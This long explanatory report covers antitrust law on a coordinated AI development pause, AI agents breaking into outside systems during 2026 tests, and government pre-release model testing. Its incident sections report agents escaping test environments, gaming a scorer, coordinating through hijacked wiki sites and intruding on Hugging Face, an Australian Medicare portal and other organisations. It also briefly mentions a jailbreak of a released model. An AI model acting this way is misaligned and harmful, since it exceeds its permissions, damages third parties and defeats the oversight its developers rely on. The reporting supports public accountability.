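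The plaintiffs also claim an unusual kind of harm. Antitrust plaintiffs normally point to a price that rose, but these plaintiffs say they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If the slowdown makes a $20 subscription worth $19, for example, the overcharge is $1. They want three times their losses, which the law allows, and an order stopping the agreement.

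The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected the products, since it was only days old when they sued. To win damages, they would have to show how good the models would have been without it, and nobody outside OpenAI can say even how much its own pauses delayed it. A court order to prevent future harm may be easier to obtain, because they would only have to show a threatened loss.

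The plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding for itself to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they say antitrust law forbids only the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also accept that companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. On this view, OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay are lawful as long as each company decided alone. But if the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, individual accountability will produce too few such pauses.

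### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two main tests.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by creating a product that none of them could make alone. The plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit. The court weighs the harm to competition against the benefit.

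A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, meaning the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists. The court does not consider whether it did harm or had a good purpose. Price fixing is the best-known example. Another is the output restriction, in which competitors agree to produce, develop or sell less. A joint pause takes this form because competitors agree to stop developing products they would otherwise sell, and the *per se* rule applies even though their motive differs from a cartel's.

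Courts have sometimes made exceptions. Felstead cites a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams cannot offer a product unless they agree on some rules. The Court also recognised that judges may hesitate to apply the *per se* rule to an arrangement they have little experience with. AI companies could argue that courts lack experience with pauses in AI training, since no court has ruled on one. It would be harder for them to argue that their product depends on an agreement, because they already sell chatbots without agreeing to pause.

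### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ethics code's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers competing on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not justify their rule by arguing that competition was bad.

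The engineers' argument closely resembles the case for a joint pause, since both rest on the claim that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might treat an AI pause more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who had no part in hiring the engineer. The cases differ mainly in scale, and the Supreme Court didn't say in its 1978 decision that a large enough danger would change the result.

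Companies would do better to argue that their cooperation helps competition. A shared test for dangerous abilities could let customers compare models and encourage companies to compete on safety. That argument works for common standards, but it is much weaker for an agreement to stop work.

The precedent also troubles some people who want to help the companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a panel of antitrust experts in November. One expert warned that the 1978 decision arguably bars courts from weighing safety against lost competition, and that allowing this would encourage companies to justify cartels by citing other social goals.

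### Which versions carry the most risk

The four versions of a coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett described differ in who makes promises to whom, and this largely determines the legal risk. Felstead's analysis suggests this order, from the safest to the riskiest:

| Version | Risk under Section 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Law | None, if companies only do what the law requires | They obey the government and do not need to agree with one another |
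| Voluntary | Low | Each company decides alone, so there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Considerable | Companies sign only with the auditor, but a failed test at one stops work at the others |
| Contract | Highest | Rivals promise one another to stop developing products |

The voluntary version is legally safe only if each company decides independently. Courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as an agreement between rivals, so OpenAI could lawfully respond to Anthropic's delay by delaying a model of its own. But if their executives had agreed to this beforehand in the working group, the two delays could be evidence of a conspiracy.

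The shared auditor gives the companies a better argument for applying the rule of reason, particularly if the tests are objective and the auditor has no discretion over the result. But a court can still treat the separate contracts as a single agreement, because each company would sign expecting its rivals to sign too, and the contracts would have the same effect as a deal among them all. Making a pause a condition of membership in an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would not avoid the problem either, since the rule that the Supreme Court struck down in 1978 was also a professional association's rule for its members.

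The features that make a pause credible would also help plaintiffs prove an agreement. Plaintiffs could cite the contract between developers A, B and C in the earlier example, use the notices of failed tests to show that rivals discussed their products, and use the inspection records and penalties to show that the commitment was real. A price-fixing cartel needs much the same arrangements, because its members are also tempted to cheat. If a court found the pause illegal, it would also be unlikely to make B pay the penalty, so the contract would fail to deter cheating.

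A vague public promise carries less legal risk, but rivals have little reason to trust it. Of the four versions, only a law can be strictly enforced with low antitrust risk.

### Does the fear exceed the law?

Some lawyers think the companies are too nervous. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. Several members of the Chamber of Commerce's panel also thought existing law could separate honest safety work from a cartel, and one suggested using a standard-setting organisation. This view is persuasive for shared tests, common standards and warnings about attacks, which don't require anyone to produce less, but it is less persuasive for a binding pause.

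Felstead replies that a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of a lawsuit as well as the chance of losing it. The company could face years of litigation, further class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. Courts also triple the damages. Suppose that 30 million people each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a year-long agreement made their subscriptions worth 5% less. Each has lost $12, which makes $360 million in total and $1.08 billion after tripling. Each company in the conspiracy is liable for the whole sum, even if it played a small part.

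The expected legal cost of agreeing to a joint pause can leave both developers better off racing, even if they trust each other completely. With the invented payoffs, a joint pause is worth 4 more to each developer than a race, so this happens when the agreement exposes each of them to an expected legal cost above 4.

*Buist* supports Felstead on one point, since the companies faced a suit within a week of the essay, before any customer could have noticed a slower product. The case does not show that they would lose. Fear of antitrust law also did not keep OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from talking. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls that fear a central obstacle, but accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Antitrust law is a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to slow down, so removing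 the legal risk might produce less cooperation than the companies' public statements suggest.

### What rivals already share

Several of the companies have agreed to share some information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced a voluntary agreement under which its members can tell one another about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities. Members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any start-ups. Felstead notes that the Forum has published very little about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how much the members exchange.

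Warning a competitor about a security flaw carries little antitrust risk, because both companies can fix the flaw and keep competing. The risk grows when companies share information that reveals when a rival will train or release a model, or when they agree on how to respond to what they share, and a joint pause requires them to do both.

The Forum's caution is clearest on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale by gaining access to their models deceptively. Each American company sees only part of the activity, so they could detect more by comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members had been very cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation,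 and because of antitrust concerns "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

Copying affects how long a pause can last. Meserole said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped reduce that lead to 4 to 6 months. A six-week delay would use up 35% of a four-month lead, three times the share of a 12-month lead. By discouraging a joint defence against copying, antitrust law may therefore make even a lawful, unilateral pause more harmful to national security.

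American companies might protect their lead if they all limited new models to trusted customers at first. If only one did so, Chinese laboratories could copy a similar model from another company. But an agreement to limit releases could count as an output restriction. Companies would face the same problem if they agreed to give the government more time to examine models before release.

Fear of antitrust law may also have narrowed joint testing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already released to the public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. Protecting trade secrets would be another good reason, since a company learns much more from testing a rival's next product than from testing its current one.

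### Ways to make cooperation lawful

A law requiring developers to pause would solve the antitrust problem most completely. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and the law would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary deal. It would have to require the pause, because informal approval from officials does not protect companies that agree among themselves. Amodei's proposed waiting period could meet this condition if Congress passed it.

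Federal guidance would be quicker. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies could say which safety projects they regard as harmless, and when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. But guidance wouldn't bind the courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers who filed *Buist*.

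Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A letter suits a detailed plan, such as a shared auditor with fixed tests, because officials can examine the terms before the plan begins. But a letter often takes months, and researchers who find a dangerous flaw may need to call a competitor the same day. Like guidance, a letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

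Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts would rather have guidance or a prompt letter than an exemption. Some feared that Congress would write a bad rule that would be hard to change, and one pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. These are good reasons to keep an exemption narrow. But guidance and letters mainly reduce the risk from federal agencies, and the suit the companies now face comes from their customers.

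Congress has written narrower protections before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It does not cover agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary restrictions tied to specific dangers. In April 2014, the agencies announced that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained unsure, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption for such sharing.

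On July 23, 2026, four members of Congress from both parties introduced a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect information-sharing, assistance and coordinated delays aimed at certain risks, including theft by hostile states, help with building weapons, a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or shut down AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law.

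A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. That is a strict test for a pause, because a pause also saves money and gives a company time to catch up with a rival. Plaintiffs could still sue and demand internal documents to show a mixed motive. Just Security argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but its writers helped develop the proposal. The same safeguards could make cautious lawyers reluctant to rely on the exemption. In a case like *Buist*, the bill would help more than guidance because it would give the companies a defence against private plaintiffs.

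### Washington's response

Federal officials have so far been suspicious of the companies' motives. In mid-September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible. A law requiring the pause would make an exemption unnecessary, but an exemption could cover the months or years before such a law passed. Ferguson may be more open to guidance, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines.

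By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse" and proposes a way to hold safety talks without an exemption. The broad request deserves this suspicion more than Amodei's original one did, because he had asked for a waiver covering only certain safety conversations.

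In mid-November the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety cooperation. The companies therefore have neither an exemption nor a clear official statement of what they may do together.

### European law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint pause fits that description at least as well as it fits the Sherman Act's prohibition.

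EU law lets companies justify even a serious restriction on competition if they show that it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that it does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A short pause to fix a shared security flaw might meet these conditions, but it would be hard to show that a halt by every leading developer meets the last one.

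The EU's special rules for joint research do not help much, because they list the "quicker launch" of new products among the benefits to consumers, and a pause delays new products. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Those companies held back a technology that would have benefited the public, while AI developers would say they were delaying a dangerous one. But the case shows the Commission will punish an agreement to slow technical progress even if the agreement doesn't fix prices.

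The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but private plaintiffs in the EU can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much as in the United States. A company planning a joint pause would therefore worry more about the regulator in Europe and more about lawsuits from its customers in the United States.

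## What followed when companies disclosed incidents

Antitrust law gives developers a reason to be careful about what they tell each other, but what they tell governments, the public and the people they have harmed is a separate decision. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each acknowledged that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during internal work. Some admissions came before anyone outside had noticed a problem, and others only after a victim or a journalist had.

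### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
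| June 27 | A security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 and 6 | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service, took it offline and told the software's maker about the flaw |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
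| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own network started an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the attack to its agents and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It told Hugging Face about its role the same day and the public the next. OpenAI had been slower to recognize the problem. Staff had noticed warning signs about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

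OpenAI's first account also got the agents' motive partly wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken in to get the test's answers. On August 26, METR (2026) and the nonprofit Redwood Research published a fuller explanation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test, according to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept their cheating. The investigators told Forlini (2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents joined the attack.

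OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, agrees that many agents already had the answers. It adds that the effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat. The report also traced 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board to 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. This finding is useful to any developer because it suggests that impossible tasks make agents more likely to misbehave.

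The outside investigation had limits. According to the report's opening statement, which beSpacific reposted, three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had chosen. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked.

The choice of period mattered within days, when other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had apparently left on an abandoned German website and suggested that the company had known by June. On September 5 the company acknowledged that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards and said such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

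### Anthropic, Meta and the Australian portal

OpenAI's July statement led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told Claude that everything was a simulation, and Claude broke into three real organisations. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

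In its post, Anthropic described what each model had done and where the company's own checks had failed. It also compared itself favourably with OpenAI, stressing that it had found the incidents through its own review and that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out.

Meta said much less. On August 5, the technology publication The Information reported that a Meta model had broken into another organisation's system, and Meta confirmed it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the contractor also involved in Anthropic's incidents (The Star, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). It promised to give a full account later. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

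The longest known delay between discovering an incident and notifying those affected involved a government. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

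| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11 to 13 | From April | Not stated | June 19 |
| Company discovers it | July 20 | July 24 | Not stated | By August 12 |
| Notice to the party harmed | July 20 | July 27, to the two it could reach | Not stated | September 10 |
| Notice to a government | None mentioned on July 21 | None mentioned on July 30 | Not stated | September 10, since the agency was the party harmed |
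| Publication | July 21 | July 30 | August 5, after a press report | By September 24, by the Australian government |

Most of the delay came before discovery. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident and then three days to notify the victims. A deadline that runs from the day a company discovers an incident would not shorten those three months, and could even reward a company for not looking for incidents.

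The Australian case is different because at least 29 days passed between discovery and notice. OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face in the middle of that period. Finding real break-ins among billions of runs takes time, which may explain part of the delay. It does not explain why the notice went to a public inbox.

### What officials and litigants did next

Lawmakers reacted first. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down or limit their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. On August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) told Meta she appreciated its sharing preliminary findings, then asked 18 questions, including when Meta had told the victim and whether it had told any federal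 agency.

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on September 9 that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime". The next day, Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, had opened an inquiry. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and demanded internal documents and answers to 16 questions.

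The FTC, which enforces antitrust law and polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger tools than a senator's letter. It opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and on October 14 it demanded documents from the first two, as *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its share offering to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives, as *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported.

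The request for marketing materials suggests how disclosure could support a deception case. If a company advertises its models as safe and then describes in detail how its safeguards failed, the FTC can compare the disclosure with the advertising. A company that had never advertised its safety would be at less risk of such a case.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers think an exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

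On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. To show the danger, they cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

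### Punished for the break-ins or for the admissions?

Reactions to a break-in are usually hard to separate from reactions to the company's report of it, so separating them requires asking what would have happened if the company had said less. In the Hugging Face case, probably not much would have changed, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records. OpenAI could have gained a few days by staying silent, but it would then have looked as though it had hidden an attack. The Kill Switch Act is therefore mainly a response to what the agents did rather than to OpenAI's disclosure.

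The disclosure contributed more to the Senate inquiry. Hawley wrote that he was acting on the findings in OpenAI's August report, and complained that the company had redacted important details. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for its logs and received a reply without them. He called the reply insufficient and wrote that it revealed "significant security errors", a response that would support a lawyer's advice against answering.

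But the sharpest criticism was about what OpenAI had left out. Blumenthal asked why the company had not disclosed the German website and why the outside investigators had seen data from only one week. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also criticised OpenAI's response to the Australian incident. The company had found no sign that its agent reached patient records, so prompt notice might have limited the government's reaction. Instead, the government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and gained an argument for the AI safety law it plans for 2027.

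It is harder to tell whether disclosure or concealment led to the FTC's investigation. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it began amid scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. This suggests that concealment was one cause, but Anthropic had published its three incidents two months earlier and received the same kind of demand as OpenAI. The FTC might never have known about those incidents without Anthropic's post.

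Meta is the closest comparison, since it had a similar incident, used the same contractor and said far less. The October reports did not name it among the companies that had to hand over documents. This is only weak evidence that saying little helped, because Meta confirmed one break-in whereas Anthropic had three, and by late October the FTC said that people at other, unnamed companies had also received demands for testimony.

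The November suit has little to do with the break-ins or the reports of them. The nonprofits also sued Google and SpaceX's AI division, which were not among the three companies that disclosed incidents that summer. They relied on what executives had said about AI in general. A suit like this penalises companies for speaking frankly about risk, whether or not anything has gone wrong there.

The known cases can show what happened to companies that disclosed an incident or got caught, but not whether they did worse than companies that stayed silent. Incidents that companies successfully hid are missing from the record, and there may be many of them. Of the four victims whose side of the story is known (Hugging Face, two of Anthropic's three and Services Australia), only Hugging Face appears to have noticed the intrusion without help. If victims usually miss these break-ins, the public learns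 of most of them only when the developer checks its own records and chooses to disclose what it finds.

### Why a legal department prefers silence

A company's lawyers would first consider how a disclosure could be used in court. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they let plaintiffs use a company's own words against it. OpenAI's admission that it missed early signals and its account of the June 27 decision to let the test continue could both help a plaintiff prove negligence. Anthropic went further, writing that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Engineers write this way so that colleagues will report mistakes without fear, but a lawyer would worry that Anthropic's sentence could weaken any later attempt to make Irregular share the cost.

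Federal evidence rules bar plaintiffs from using a company's later safety improvements to prove that it had been negligent. But many courts don't extend this rule to a report explaining what went wrong, so disclosing a fault can carry more legal risk than fixing it.

Blumenthal's remark about a federal crime also gives developers reason to worry about prosecution. The main federal hacking law requires intentional access, and no court has settled whether a developer intends what its agents do against its wishes. Records showing that staff knew of earlier escapes and continued testing would help a prosecutor, so developers have a reason not to publish them.

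Lawyers also try to preserve privilege, the right to keep certain communications out of court. Privilege covers confidential exchanges made to obtain legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation, but neither protection extends to the underlying facts. OpenAI said it had outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, "retained to assist counsel". Companies commonly use this arrangement when they hope to protect their investigators' work.

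Legal protections don't always keep an investigation report from plaintiffs. After the bank Capital One suffered a large data breach in 2019, a federal court ordered it to give customers' lawyers the investigators' report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that gives a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. A developer that shares privileged documents with a regulator in confidence may therefore have to give them to anyone who sues it, unless a statute provides otherwise.

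An American securities rule requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. The rule covers the company's own systems, so it would apply more clearly if an AI agent took over its developer's servers than if it broke into somebody else's.

Outside such duties, a company can be legally safer saying nothing than telling part of the truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main antifraud rule, though they can sue over half-truths. OpenAI published its July statement within a day and then had to revise its explanation of why the agents acted as they did. A listed company in the same position would have to weigh speed against the risk that shareholders would later call the early version misleading.

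The advice against disclosing incidents reverses when a company sells shares, because it can be liable to investors for leaving a required and important fact out of its offering documents, even if it did not mean to mislead them. Anthropic, which listed in November, had good reason to make its incidents public before then.

A company's reputation can suffer without a court case. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in frontier models and that customers were giving security more weight when choosing suppliers. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, asked what chance other organisations had if the developers could not contain their own models.

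### When silence costs more

But a company that stays silent risks being found out. Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosing its incidents would cost a company $50 million in legal fees and lost business, and that exposure would cost it $200 million. Silence is then cheaper on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. If each incident independently has a 10% chance of coming to light, hiding a single incident is cheaper than disclosing it, but the chance that at least one comes out rises to 27% with three incidents and 65% with ten.

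A company whose agents often misbehave should therefore expect the misbehavior to become public. Employees and outside researchers can both expose it. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". In late September the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website, according to TechSpot. OpenAI had not confirmed this, but it did disclose that agents had used developer keys found online to access Census Bureau data.

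Sharing a contractor further raises the odds that an incident will become known. Once Anthropic had told Irregular about the open internet connection, other customers' tests were an obvious place to look. Nobody has established that Meta's incident came to light this way, but a developer that shares a contractor with its rivals cannot control when the contractor's mistakes become known.

Early disclosure can also earn leniency. The Justice Department promises better treatment to companies that report their own offences, cooperate and repair the damage, but generally only if they come forward before exposure is imminent. Anthropic met that condition better than OpenAI did over Hugging Face, because none of the victims in Anthropic's case was known to have noticed anything. The FTC's demands show that early disclosure doesn't spare a company from investigation. It may still affect the outcome,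 but the agency hasn't finished investigating.

The goodwill that disclosure earns is harder to measure, but METR thanked OpenAI for its data and called the access an excellent precedent, and Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing. Candour may also help with recruitment, if Amodei is right that job candidates compare companies' safety practices. Disclosure did not visibly frighten Anthropic's investors, though they may have cared more about its revenue than its honesty. The company completed its record share sale less than four months after admitting to the break-ins, while the FTC's investigation was under way.

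Much of the benefit of disclosure goes to others. OpenAI's statement of July 21 prompted Anthropic's review, and six days later two organisations learned of break-ins they had missed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised clients that the two companies' disclosures had made the risk "no longer hypothetical". This warning helps firms that use AI agents protect themselves, and makes it harder for any developer to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the next escape. OpenAI bore the burden of disclosing first and could not charge anyone for the warning.

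## Government access to models before release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their agents after the damage was done. Governments want access to models before customers get them, so that they can examine a dangerous model while its developer can still fix it. A developer that agrees hands over its most valuable unreleased product, and may also give officials the evidence they will use to delay its sale.

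Britain created what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and several leading developers agreed at a summit that November to let governments test new models. In August 2024, its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept it in the Commerce Department. Testers at both bodies look for dangerous abilities, try to get round a model's safeguards and tell the developer what they found. Neither body can block a release, so if testers find something alarming, they can advise the developer, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

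### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 that gave the security agencies a larger role. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several departments to create classified benchmarks for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides when those abilities make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. The partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

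Under the order, the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners have it to themselves. A developer that gave officials a model on March 1 could send it to partners on March 31 and still have no date for releasing it to ordinary customers. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, for example, misreads the 30 days as a wait before public release.

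A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For a developer three months ahead of a rival that doesn't have to wait, 90 days would use up almost all of its commercial lead, 30 days a third of it, and 14 days about 15%.

Unlike the state and European laws that impose duties on developers, this arrangement is voluntary. Section 3 of the order, which sets it up, includes a statement that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power to restrict exports, which it used ten days later. Section 5 also gives companies no right to enforce the order in court, so a developer can't sue under the order if officials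 keep a model for longer than 30 days.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but showed it only to selected companies. Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, reviewed it at the White House on August 4, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Axios reported that week that companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would examine their models. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

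### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale.

Anthropic had done roughly what developers are expected to do under a voluntary system. It had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government and AISI had also helped test Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

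Information from Amazon prompted the government to act. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and the company had told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios.

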